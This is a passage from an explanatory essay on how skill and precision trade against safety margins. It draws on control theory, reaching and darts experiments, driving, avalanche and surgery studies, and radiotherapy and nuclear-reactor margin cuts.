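A wrong assumption about the front car's braking can also add more to the required gap than the response time does. If the front car actually brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 11 fewer metres than the formula predicts. That is nearly twice the 6 metres the quick car travels before it brakes.

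### Why suppressing one error makes another worse

Many systems face disturbances at several frequencies at once. A car in a crosswind, for example, meets both slow changes in the wind and quick gusts. A driver who steers hard against every push will cancel the slow ones, but her corrections to the quick ones may arrive late and add to the next swing.

This is more than a matter of bad driving. In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Stein (2003) explains a result that goes back to Hendrik Bode. Engineers define *sensitivity* at each frequency as the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. A sensitivity below 1 means that feedback helps, and one above 1 means that it makes things worse. If an engineer plots the logarithm of sensitivity against frequency, the area between the curve and zero, counting the parts below zero as negative, obeys a simple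 rule:

total area = 0 for a stable system

total area = π × (sum of the growth rates) for an unstable system

The *Bode integrals* imply that any improvement in a stable system at some frequencies is matched by an equal deterioration at others. In an unstable system, such as an upright stick, the deterioration is larger than the improvement. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it.

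Real equipment behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*. Above it, structures bend in ways that engineers cannot model well, and computers don't sample often enough. The designer therefore has to fit all the dirt in below that frequency. Without this limit, the designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an endless range of high frequencies that nobody would notice it.

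Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft usually needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes some of the lift. At low speeds, any pitching of the nose grew at about 6 per second, as fast as the lean of an upright stick about a foot long when it starts to fall. No pilot could have controlled that by hand for long. The bandwidth available for control was about 40 radians per second, or about 6 cycles per second.

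From these two numbers and the performance they wanted, the engineers could calculate that any controller would magnify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. For a stable aircraft, the minimum would have been about 1.08. Military rules also required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees, which measures how much extra lag the control loop can take before it becomes unstable. Stein's prototype controller could reach only 35 degrees. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the standard, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption.

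The X-29 then completed 374 test flights without an accident, so a thinner margin than the rules allowed did work, at least in a research programme where engineers measured the stability margins in flight. Stein still did not recommend copying it. His rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, and the X-29's was less than seven times. Under this rule, a design has a margin in speed of response, which replaces some of the distance a stable design would keep from danger.

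### When the correction runs out

Stein also warns that feedback can hold an unstable system only within a limited range. A controller can push only so hard, and a control surface can move only so fast. If a disturbance is too large, the system diverges even with the controller working at its limits.

He simulated a controller for the X-29 with a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move. After small commands the aircraft overshot by about 100% but settled down. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft went out of control only slightly beyond that point. Someone who tested it with small commands would not have seen how close it was to losing control.

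The Swedish fighter JAS 39 Gripen had this problem in practice. Like the X-29, it was unstable, though its deviations grew only about half as fast. In February 1989 a prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights, and the pilot survived with minor injuries. Investigators blamed unstable oscillations that arose when the control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow commands. Engineers redesigned the control rules, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded, and the manufacturer had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

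Stein had pointed out in his original lecture, before the second crash, that a redesign could achieve only a limited improvement. Engineers could make the controller gentler so that it demanded slower movements, but by the Bode integrals it would then suppress disturbances less well. He did not say that this made a second crash likely, and a later version of the aircraft went into production.

People balancing sticks lose the ability to correct in the same two ways. Debnath and colleagues estimated that one of their balancers could recover the stick from a lean of up to 10 degrees, and the other from up to 20. Both also needed room to move the hand. When the arm is fully stretched or the hand meets the chest, the balancer can no longer move the fingertip under the stick, and in their simulations the stick falls within one or two seconds. A balancer therefore still needs a margin, both in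 the angle of the stick and in the reach of the arm.

The controller can also fail. A stable aircraft will usually keep flying for a while if its automatic controls stop working, but in an unstable one, Stein writes, "you eject or you die." He says that even the best electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The X-29 therefore had three digital control channels, so two could outvote a faulty one. If each channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail in the same hour about three times in a million hours.

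That calculation doesn't help if all three channels share a design error, because they will then fail together and give the same wrong output. The X-29 therefore also carried three analogue channels with simpler control rules. Quick correction had removed the need for a stable airframe, but the designers needed a good deal of backup equipment to keep that correction working.

### Optimal for the wrong system

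A quick, powerful controller in perfect working order can also fail because its designer's model of the system was slightly wrong. Engineers often use a mathematical model to calculate the controller that keeps deviations small with the least effort. If that controller can measure everything that matters, the theory guarantees that the loop will stay stable even when the real system responds to the controls almost twice or half as strongly as the model predicts.

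Most controllers have only a few noisy measurements and must estimate the rest of the system's state. Engineers call the optimal design for this case a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the theory guarantees no margins for this design.

He proved it with a small example. Let m be the strength of the system's real response divided by the response in the model, so that m is 1 if the model is exact. The controlled system can be stable only if

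1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

where d rises with the size of the disturbances that the designer expects, and f rises with the importance that the designer gives to removing deviations. If the designer sets both quantities to 1 in Doyle's example, d and f are each about 4.24, and m has to lie between about 0.88 and 1.06. If both settings are 10,000, m has to lie between 0.99 and 1.0001. A system that responds just a fiftieth of a percent more strongly than the model would then run away, although the controller is the best possible one for the model.

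Doyle concluded that engineers have to check the margins of each design because the theory does not guarantee them, though one counterexample does not show that every optimal controller is fragile. A test on a system that matched the model exactly would measure the controller's performance, but not how little the system had to change before the controller failed.

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later described a similar pattern in many kinds of systems and called it *highly optimized tolerance*. One of their examples is a forest in which sparks usually land in one corner. To get the most timber, the owner puts many firebreaks in that corner and few elsewhere. The forest can then be much denser than one that grew at random and still lose little to the usual fires. But if sparks begin to land in the opposite corner, hardly anything stops the fires from spreading, and the losses can be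 enormous. The same choices that made the forest productive also made it fragile to disturbances the owner hadn't planned for.

Engineers responded to results like Doyle's with *robust control*. The designer states how wrong the model might be, for example that the system may respond up to 10% more or less strongly than expected, and then looks for a controller that works acceptably across that whole range, even if it does worse than the optimal one when the model is exact. Doyle had suggested a step in this direction in 1978, which was to design the estimator as if the system were noisier than it is. The estimator is then no longer optimal, but the loop may tolerate larger errors in the model.

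Leong and Doyle's minimum for the stick holds for every possible controller, so a designer who cannot accept it has to change the system rather than the controller, by making the stick longer, the delay shorter or the measurements better. Kovacs and colleagues found that, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, allowing for a 10% error in the reaction to the angle more than doubles the length of the shortest stick that can be balanced. The extra length is a margin against errors in the control.

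Robust control gives no guarantee outside the stated range, and somebody has to choose that range. In the rule for following distance, a designer could cover every case by assuming that the car in front might stop instantly. At 30 metres per second, even the car that responds in 0.2 seconds would then have to stay about 122 metres back instead of 65. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally if every driver made it. They want regulators to set a reasonable figure for the hardest braking a driver must expect, and they accept that an accident might happen if a car ever brakes harder.

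## Do skilled people keep the safety that their skill allows?

People usually set their own margins as they go, by choosing how fast to drive or how close to cut, whereas the designer of a controller can calculate its margin in advance. To keep the safety that their skill allows, people have to both judge how much margin they need and want to keep it. Psychologists have studied this judgement in laboratories. Accident records give less clear evidence of what people want, because skilled and unskilled people also differ in many other ways.

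### Aiming next to a penalty

In an experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, a person has a fraction of a second to touch a green circle on a screen. Touching it earns points, but touching a red circle that partly overlaps it loses them. Because of the rush, the finger often lands some way from where the person aimed. Anyone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one, and anyone who aims too far from the red one will often miss the green one. The best aim point is in between, and it is further from the red circle for people whose touches scatter more.

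Trommershäuser and her colleagues found that adults chose aim points close to the best ones. Dekker and Nardini (2015), in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, repeated the experiment with 15 adults and 48 children aged 6 to 11. The adults again came close to the best aim, but the children aimed too near the penalty area and lost points. The children also estimated how often they would hit circles of various sizes, and mistakes in these estimates did not explain their risky aim. They may have combined the chances and the points badly, or used some other rule for choosing where to aim.

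Adults can also trade speed against accuracy. In a study by Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, the target steadily lost value as time passed, so a slow, accurate touch earned little. Thirteen of the 16 participants performed about as well as someone who had calculated the best speed.

People notice only some changes in their own scatter. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (Hudson, Tassinari and Landy, 2010) used moving images that pulled the hand to the left or right at random. For eight of the nine participants, this increased the sideways scatter by between about 60% and 90% and left the vertical scatter unchanged. Participants widened their margin by about the same amount wherever the penalty lay, which left too little room when it was to the left or right of the target and more than they needed when it was above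 or below.

### Where to aim a dart

Darts players face the same problem on a more complicated target. The board has 20 numbered segments, and a dart in the narrow treble ring scores three times the segment's number. The treble 20 is worth 60 points, the most on the board, but the segments on either side of the 20 are 5 and 1. Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts*, point out that most players aim at the treble 20 regardless of skill, although this is not always the best choice.

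Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, calculated the best aim for players whose darts scatter equally in all directions. A player with a standard deviation below 1.6 centimetres should aim at the treble 20. Just above that, the best target jumps to the treble 19, near the bottom of the board. As the scatter grows further, the best aim moves in a curve towards the centre. A player who always aims at the treble 20, whatever their scatter, can lose up to 7.5 points per three darts. Kendall (2016), in *Why the dartboard looks like it does*, cites work by Tibshirani in which a poor player averages 10.2 points a dart by aiming at the treble 20 and 12.8 by throwing at random.

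The best target also depends on the shape of the scatter. If a player's darts scatter twice as much vertically as horizontally, which may be common because of the way people throw, the treble 20 remains the best target up to a horizontal scatter of 1.8 centimetres. The best target then becomes the treble 19, and at 2.3 centimetres it becomes the 11, on the left of the board. A small loss of skill can therefore mean that a player should aim at a completely different part of the board.

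The treble 20 is a sensible target for the best darts players, though they miss it more often than they hit it. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (Haugh and Wang, 2024) reports that the top 16 professionals hit it on 41.2% of 117,600 attempts in the 2019 season. These players also choose targets where a miss does little harm. To win, a player must reach exactly zero with a dart in the outer ring, which counts double. Someone who needs 32 can aim at the double 16, and if the dart lands in the single 16, the double 8 will still finish the game. After a similar miss at an odd double, the player would need at least two more darts. Only 1,866 of the professionals' 16,777 attempts at a double were at the ten odd ones.

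Haugh and Wang also looked at match decisions that surprised commentators, and concluded from two examples that players often know their own skill better than the commentators. So people may learn where to aim from long experience, at least in a game where they see the score of every dart.

### Practice steadies the hand more than it corrects the margin

*Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2016) tested whether people adjust their margin as they become more accurate. Participants had to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal, but no later. Their score rose steadily the longer they waited, up to 100 points at 2.3 seconds. A later press scored nothing and set off an unpleasant alarm and a flashing red lamp, so the best plan was to aim a little early.

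How early to aim depends on the player's scatter. Waiting a millisecond longer earns an extra 1/23 of a point if the press is still in time, but slightly raises the chance of losing about 100 points. At the best margin, these two effects cancel out. The table shows the results for the scatter of two example players from Ota and colleagues, along with two worse margins for the steadier player.

| Scatter (milliseconds) | Margin (milliseconds) | Late presses | Average score |
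|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 356 (best) | 3.9% | 80.5 |
| 83 | 182 (best) | 1.4% | 90.7 |
| 83 | 125 | 6.6% | 87.9 |
| 83 | 300 | 0.02% | 86.9 |

The steadier player has 59% less scatter but should cut the margin by only 49%. An ideal player in this game therefore uses some of the extra skill to score more and the rest to fail less often. Agent B stayed the same number of standard deviations from the limit as the less skilled agent A, and so cut the margin by more than would be best in this game.

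The third row shows why a good average score reveals little about safety. The steadier player aims 57 milliseconds too close to the deadline, which loses only about 3% of the points but makes the player late almost five times as often. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* makes the related criticism that near-perfect scores in the touch-screen experiments are not a sensitive test of whether people know their own scatter.

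Ota and colleagues had 15 people practise this task 2,250 times over nine days. Their scatter fell until the fourth day and then levelled off, and their scores improved. But at the end, ten of the 15 still aimed too close to the deadline or too far from it. Most of these ten had made the same kind of mistake on the first day. One participant aimed close to the deadline regardless of scatter. Another correctly aimed closer as the scatter shrank, but always stayed too far away.

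So practice does not necessarily make people reckless. By the last day, the participants split almost evenly between those who seemed drawn to risk and those who seemed to avoid it. But practice corrected the margin far less than it reduced the scatter. The learners who sent a puck to a target soon lost their bias, because they could see how far off they were after every attempt. In the button task, players can also see how early or late each press was, but not how early they should have aimed. They have to work out from many presses whether their margin suits their scatter, and the right margin changes as the scatter shrinks.

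*Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* found that showing people their own scatter directly did not help. Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, compared several kinds of feedback. They asked 120 people to look quickly at a bar. Looking at one half earned points, and looking at the other half lost twice as many. Both the rewards and the penalties grew towards the middle, so the largest reward was right beside the largest penalty.

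Some participants saw where their gaze had landed, and others saw how many points they had won. They got this feedback for each attempt individually or as a summary of the last 30 attempts, shown either after every attempt or once every 30. Those who saw their points for each individual attempt did best. They scored more than those who saw where each glance had landed, and they differed less from one another. Even so, 47% of their attempts landed closer to the middle than the best range for their scatter, compared with 30% in the other groups.

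In the second half of the experiment, Wolf and colleagues added random errors to the feedback to make people seem less accurate than they were. Participants became more cautious, but they moved away from the penalty by only about a third of the distance that the apparent scatter called for. They may have blamed the equipment, since the experimenters had told them they were now using a different method to work out where participants had looked. Participants' true scores also rose. Wolf and colleagues would expect this if people had previously lost most of their points by taking too much risk, but by then everyone had also had 300 practice attempts.

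Drivers get much worse feedback than these participants. Driving fast saves time immediately, but the penalty may not come for years. The experiments suggest that people in this position can become very accurate without learning how much margin they need.

### Racing drivers on ordinary roads

Many people expect racing drivers to be unusually safe on public roads. The US road safety agency once considered a "Master Driver's License", which would have given highly skilled drivers special privileges. Williams and O'Neill tested the idea behind this licence in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (1974). They compared the official driving records of Sports Car Club of America national competition licence holders in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same age and sex.

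In all three states the racing drivers had more crashes per person. They also had more speeding offences, other moving offences and non-moving offences. Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, discusses two explanations unrelated to skill. The racing drivers reported driving more each year, but further analysis indicated that the extra distance did not explain the whole difference. Racing may also attract people who take risks anyway. The racing drivers might have crashed even more without their extra skill, although Evans thinks this improbable.

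The study shows that high skill does not guarantee a low crash rate, which is enough to undermine the case for a master's licence. It cannot show that learning to race makes anyone a worse driver. *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes* (Heesch and Ng, 2017) reviewed this study and later research and found that motor sport is associated with risky driving and speeding offences, but judged the studies too few and too poorly controlled for a reliable conclusion.

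Age differences also suggest that driving skill is not what matters most for safety. According to *Driver behavior* (1991), an earlier version of Evans's chapter, 20-year-olds have much better eyesight and reactions than older drivers. Yet drivers of 40 have only about a sixth as many severe crashes per distance travelled as 20-year-olds. Older drivers have more practice at reading traffic, which is also a skill, but *Driver behavior* argues that this could explain only a small part of the difference. Photographs of cars on ordinary roads showed younger drivers going faster and following more closely.

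Evans distinguishes what a driver can do, which he calls performance, from what the driver chooses to do, which he calls behaviour. A driver can use extra ability to go faster, overtake in smaller gaps or talk on the phone. In a study of Adelaide streets with a limit of 60 kilometres per hour, the risk of a crash that sent someone to hospital roughly doubled with every 5 kilometres per hour above the limit. If training halved a driver's risk at any given speed, driving at 65 instead of 60 would cancel the benefit.

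That estimate may be too steep, because people who speed may also drive dangerously in other ways. Data from changes to Swedish speed limits avoid some of this problem, since the changes affect everyone on the road. These data suggest that the risk of a fatal crash rises with the fourth power of speed. If so, a driver whose training had halved that risk could go 19% faster, or about 71 instead of 60 kilometres per hour, before losing the whole benefit.

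### Skid courses and better brakes

Courses in skid control are meant to prevent accidents, and the Nordic countries have tried them on a large scale. Norway made training on slippery roads compulsory for new drivers in 1979, and Glad (1988) found that young men who had taken the course had more accidents on slippery roads. Finland added skid training in 1990, and Katila and colleagues (2004) found no clear reduction in new drivers' accidents on slippery roads.

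An experiment in Sweden suggests why. Gregersen (1996) randomly assigned young drivers to two kinds of training in braking and avoiding obstacles on a slippery surface. One group practised to become as skilled as possible, while the other learned how easily their skill could prove inadequate. In a later test the two groups drove equally well, but the group that had trained for skill believed it was better. The experiment measured confidence and control on a test track rather than accidents, but it shows that training can raise drivers' confidence in their skill more than the skill itself. A driver who relies on that confidence will leave too little margin.

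Heesch and Ng's review of driver training came to a similar conclusion. Courses that teach licensed drivers technical skills do not improve safety on the road and may reduce it. Limited evidence supports courses that teach people to anticipate hazards and recognise their own limitations. One of the reviews they cite also found that 118 hours of supervised driving before the licence test significantly reduced the risk of crashing. Many of the studies had small samples or poorly matched comparison groups, so the evidence against technical courses is weaker than the number of studies might suggest.

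Better equipment can have the same effect as a gain in skill. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had these brakes and others, otherwise identical, did not. The fleet had 747 accidents in three years, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant.

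Observers also rode along as passengers, without knowing which brakes each taxi had. They found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. This is stronger evidence than the racing drivers' records, because the taxi drivers worked for the same company on the same streets and had not chosen their brakes out of a love of speed. But city taxis are only one kind of traffic, and three years of accidents in one fleet could not rule out a modest safety benefit from the brakes.

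### More training and steeper slopes

On 12 January 1993, three skiers who had just finished a two-day avalanche course left the marked boundary of the Vail ski area in Colorado. The ski patrol had warned them of dangerous conditions and they could see fresh slides nearby, but they chose a steep gully where the wind had piled up snow. They set off an avalanche that caught two of them and killed one. McCammon uses the case in *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States* to ask whether such courses make people safer or overconfident.

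McCammon studied 344 avalanche accidents between 1972 and 2000 in which he could establish the victims' training. For each accident, he counted up to seven signs of danger, such as recent avalanches nearby or an official warning, and up to six precautions, such as carrying rescue beacons or crossing a slope one at a time. He divided the number of danger signs by one plus the number of precautions to get a rough measure of the risk each group had taken.

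| Training in the group | Danger signs (median) | Precautions (median) | Relative risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Awareness of avalanches | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Basic course | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Advanced course | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

People with more training took more precautions, but they did not choose safer places. Those who had taken a basic course went to places with more danger signs than any other group did, including people who knew nothing about avalanches. McCammon suggests that trained people may also be better skiers who look for steeper slopes. The added danger offset some, but not all, of the safety that the basic group gained from its precautions, since its figure in the last column is still lower than the untrained group's.

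The formula is crude, because it gives every danger sign and every precaution the same weight. McCammon also warns that his sample contains only people who had accidents. If a course teaches people to stay at home on obviously dangerous days, those decisions don't appear in the accident records, so the trained people in his sample might be unusually bold compared with the average student. His figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many accidents the training prevented.

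Skiers with the same training may also behave differently when other people are around. *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2002), which covers 598 accidents, found that victims had often followed misleading cues, such as the presence of other people on a slope, and that their training affected how susceptible they were to these cues.

### Skilled surgeons and their patients

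In surgery, greater skill seems to mean less harm. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. Birkmeyer's team compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients.

Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Their death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%. The highest-rated surgeons were also faster, averaging 98 minutes for an operation that took the lowest-rated group 137. A surgeon who makes fewer wasted movements can finish sooner without moving any faster, so a shorter operation doesn't necessarily reduce the safety margin the way driving faster usually does.

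This comparison also has weaknesses. It included only 20 surgeons, so each quarter contained five. The surgeons chose their own videos and presumably picked good ones. The highest-rated surgeons also did more of these operations, so their patients may have benefited from experienced hospital teams as well as the surgeons' skill. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients' health, but only those in the records. Still, the difference in complications is nearly threefold, and it is in the opposite direction from the racing drivers' records.

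### Risk compensation and its critics

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks when something makes us safer. Most researchers accept that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how much of the added safety people give back. In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued for the strongest version, *risk homeostasis*, in which people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches the risk they are willing to accept, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If he was right, better skills or brakes would have no lasting effect on the accident rate per hour of driving unless the risk people were willing to accept also fell.

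Critics answered that many safety measures have worked. In January 1974, the United States lowered the speed limit on all its major highways to 55 miles per hour to save fuel. Evans reports that the average speed on rural interstate highways fell from 63.4 to 57.6 miles per hour, and deaths per distance travelled fell by 34%. Since people also covered less distance in an hour, deaths per hour of driving fell by about 40%. Drivers who were holding their risk constant would have made up for the lower speed by taking more risk in other ways. The oil crisis changed other things about traffic that year, and deaths per distance were already falling slowly, but the 34% drop was close to the 32% that the fourth-power rule predicts from the change in speed alone.

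McCammon compared his data on avalanche victims with the same theory. If homeostasis were complete, the relative risk in his table would have stayed at 1.0 for every level of training. It fell to about half for people with advanced training, so the compensation among these victims was at most partial.

The theory also assumes that drivers control a risk they can hardly sense. Fatal crashes are so rare that most people never have one, and nobody can feel the difference between a chance of one in a million and one in two million on a particular trip. The theory is hard to test if researchers infer the accepted risk from the accident rate, because a defender can then explain any fall in accidents by saying that people must have begun to want less risk.

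The psychologist Ray Fuller proposed a model that avoids this problem. In his account, the road, the traffic and the driver's own speed place a demand on the driver, whose capability rises with training and falls with tiredness or distraction. When demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control. The difference between the two determines how difficult the task feels, and drivers try to keep that feeling within a comfortable range, mainly by changing their speed. They can sense difficulty from moment to moment, but they can't sense the chance of a crash.

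In this model, a skilled driver can use up her margin without meaning to take any risk. As her skill grows, driving the same road at the same speed begins to feel easy, so she speeds up until it feels normal again. If the difficulty she feels depends on her ordinary scatter, she will end up with a margin as thin as agent B's. Lapses are too rare to make the task feel harder, so she gets no warning that they have become more dangerous.

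Fuller's model allows compensation to be incomplete. A driver may be content with an easier task, and many people do not want to go faster once they are keeping up with traffic. The model also allows for changes that drivers do not notice. If a new road surface gives more grip but feels the same, nothing prompts them to speed up.

### When skill does lower the number of accidents

When somebody else sets the pace, greater skill can go with greater safety in driving, as it does in surgery. Evans cites a study of bus and tram drivers in Helsinki from 1947 to 1973. Drivers who did better in a series of tests had markedly fewer crashes, and individual crash rates stayed stable over long periods. These drivers had to keep to a timetable, so skilled drivers could not use their extra ability to arrive early. The earlier version of his chapter adds that bus drivers in Calgary who processed information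 better also had fewer crashes at work. A similar British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

A timetable keeps the difficulty of a bus driver's task roughly constant, as the fixed-task claim requires. A surgeon performing a gastric bypass also has limited room to make the work more exciting, because the steps of the operation and the patient's anatomy constrain it. The racing drivers, the skiers and, to a lesser extent, the taxi drivers could choose how hard to make their task. This difference fits the results better than the idea that skill always improves safety or never does, although the comparison is not an experiment, since people who apply to drive a bus differ from people who take up racing.

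The rule has exceptions. Surgeons can also choose harder tasks, by accepting sicker patients or attempting operations that others refuse. Their complication rates may then rise even though their patients do better than they would have with anyone else. Managers who notice how well their drivers cope can make a timetable too tight, using up the margin even if the drivers would have preferred to keep it.

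The kind of skill also matters. The skid courses taught drivers to recover from a skid, which helps only once they are in one, and some drivers may have looked for chances to use the skill. Evans quotes a sea captain's advice that a superior seaman uses his judgement to stay out of situations that demand his skill. The professional darts players show some of that judgement when they pick a double that leaves them another chance if they miss.

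People also keep more of their margin when they bear the consequences of losing it. In the fourth year of the Munich study, the taxi company began charging its drivers for part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. The accident rate fell sharply, and Aschenbrenner and Biehl attributed this to the new rules. They could not be certain, because there was no second fleet under the old rules for comparison, but the drop was much larger than any difference in accident rates between the two kinds of brakes.

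## What happened when engineers cut margins because precision had improved?

Unlike drivers and skiers, institutions usually measure a gain in precision before they decide how much margin to give up. Bridge builders cut their safety factors as their theories improved, and some of the later bridges fell. Hospitals, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have made similar cuts in recent decades. Most of these cuts seem to have worked, but each field has a case where the thinner margin, or the precision used to justify it, did harm or could have.

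### Two millimetres around the prostate

The prostate lies between the bladder and the rectum, and it shifts as they fill and empty. The margin that radiotherapy planners add around it therefore includes part of both organs, and irradiating them can cause urinary and bowel problems. Under the van Herk recipe, a hospital with smaller errors can use a smaller margin. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can help because it shows soft tissue more clearly than computed tomography (CT), the usual X-ray method. Some MRI machines can also track the prostate during treatment and stop the beam when the gland moves out of place.

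The MIRAGE trial tested this approach with a very thin margin. The ASCO Post's *MRI-Guided vs CT-Guided SBRT for Localized Prostate Cancer* reports that Kishan and colleagues randomly assigned 156 men at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 79 to MRI guidance with a 2-millimetre margin and 77 to CT guidance with a 4-millimetre margin. Both groups were prescribed the same dose in five sessions. The main outcome was the share of men with moderate or worse (grade 2 or above) urinary side effects within 90 days. UCLA Health later reported the two-year results.

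| Side effects of grade 2 or above | MRI, 2 mm margin | CT, 4 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary, within 90 days | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| Bowel, within 90 days | 0% | 10.5% |
| Urinary, two-year follow-up | 27% | 51% |
| Bowel, two-year follow-up | 1.4% | 9.5% |

The men and their doctors knew which treatment each man received, and this may have influenced how they reported milder symptoms. Still, the differences were large and lasted.

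MIRAGE changed the imaging and the margin together, so it can't separate their effects. In *Dosimetric Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Guided Versus Reduced Margin Computed Tomography*, Courtney, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew up new plans for 16 of the CT patients, using margins of 2 millimetres instead of 4. The region due to receive the full dose shrank by about a quarter. The part of the bladder that would receive nearly the full dose fell from 4.9 cubic centimetres to 1.5, compared with 1.9 in the MRI group. The thinner margin alone might therefore account for much of the benefit.

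But these plans existed only on a computer, and a plan shows where the dose will go if the prostate is where the planners expect it to be. A hospital with poor imaging could draw the same 2-millimetre margin and spare the bladder just as well, while missing part of the tumour. Fewer side effects therefore don't show that a margin is wide enough. Doctors would have to track whether the cancer returns, which may take years to become clear.

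MIRAGE was too small to settle whether the thinner margin lets more cancers return. Suppose cancer returned within five years in 5% of men treated with the wider margin and 10% of those treated with the thinner one. With fewer than 80 men in each group, that would mean about four relapses against eight, and a standard statistical test would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. UCLA Health's account of the two-year results gives no figures for tumour control.

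A small study in Brussels suggests that cutting margins can be dangerous. Engels, Soete and colleagues (2014) compared 50 men with markers implanted in the prostate so that staff could locate it every day. The first 25 had margins of 3 to 5 millimetres, depending on the direction, and the next 25 had 6 millimetres all round. After five years, 74% of the first group were free of *biochemical failure*, a rise in a blood marker that suggests the cancer has returned, compared with 96% of the second.

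In groups of 25, that is about six or seven failures against one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with two fewer failures in the first group it probably would not have been. Engels and colleagues looked back at existing patients instead of assigning them at random, and the second group came later, when the staff had more experience. They also did not adjust the comparison of margins for other differences between the groups.

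In the same study, only 75% of men whose rectum was distended during the planning scan were free of failure at five years, against 89% of the others, and this difference remained after adjustment. This may help explain what went wrong. A full rectum can push the prostate into an unusual position and shape, which biases the plan if the rectum is emptier on treatment days. Staff can line up the markers precisely each day and still not correct a tilt or a change of shape. A margin that allowed only for the errors they could see in the markers would then be too thin.

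An earlier study from the same department had a similar result. Patients treated with daily imaging and margins of 3 to 5 millimetres had worse tumour control than those treated without daily imaging and with margins of 6 to 10 millimetres. If the narrower margins caused the difference, the hospital had cut its margins by more than its better imaging justified.

Other hospitals have cut much larger margins without visibly worse results. *Improvement in toxicity in high risk prostate cancer patients treated with image-guided* (Sveistrup, Munck af Rosenschöld and colleagues, 2014) covers 503 men treated in Copenhagen. Until 2005 the hospital used margins of 1 to 2 centimetres without daily imaging. It then introduced implanted markers and daily imaging, and cut the margins to 5 to 7 millimetres. The share of men with bowel side effects of grade 2 or above within two years fell from 57.3% to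 5.8%. After three years, 86.0% of the earlier patients and 90.3% of the later ones had no sign of the cancer progressing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The hospital also changed the shape of the beams, the dose and the limits on radiation to the rectum. Most of the men took hormone treatment for two years after radiotherapy, which can delay signs of a relapse, so three years is early to judge. Some of the earlier patients also counted as having relapsed under a looser rule, which may have made the old treatment look worse than it was.

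The studies in Brussels and Copenhagen may not conflict. If the remaining error in one direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, cutting the margin from 20 millimetres to 6 would raise the chance of exceeding it from almost nothing to 2.3%. Cutting it by another 2 millimetres would raise the chance to 9.1%, so the last 2 millimetres would add about three times as much risk as the first 14. In Copenhagen there was plenty of margin to spare, and the new margin was close to the one that worked well in Brussels.

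The Brussels results don't show that the 2-millimetre margin in MIRAGE is unsafe, because MIRAGE's MRI machine also responded to movement during treatment. But a hospital that copies the margin without that ability risks more relapses. It will see the drop in side effects within three months, but may have to wait five years to see any rise in relapses.

### A better meter and a more powerful reactor

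If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear power plant, emergency pumps have to keep the fuel cool. The hotter the reactor was running, the harder this is. From 1974, US rules required most plants to calculate the effect of such an accident as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. In a rule published with its *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed plants to assume less than 102% if they could show that they measured their power more accurately.

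Operators calculate a reactor's power from the flow of *feedwater*, the water that its heat turns into steam, because they can't measure the heat directly. A 1% error in the measured flow therefore produces an error of about 1% in the calculated power. NRC (2007) explains that if a plant buys a better flow meter and shows that its power measurement is accurate to within 0.5%, it can apply to raise its licensed power by 1.5%, because 101.5% plus an error of 0.5% still comes to the 102% assumed in the accident calculation.

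Engineers call this a *measurement uncertainty recapture* uprate. The plant does what agent B did when it used all its extra skill to narrow its margin. An industry group argued that better measurement would make plants safer, since they would be less likely to exceed the power assumed in the accident calculation. The NRC did not accept this argument for plants that used the improvement to raise their output, and said their overall margin of safety might fall slightly.

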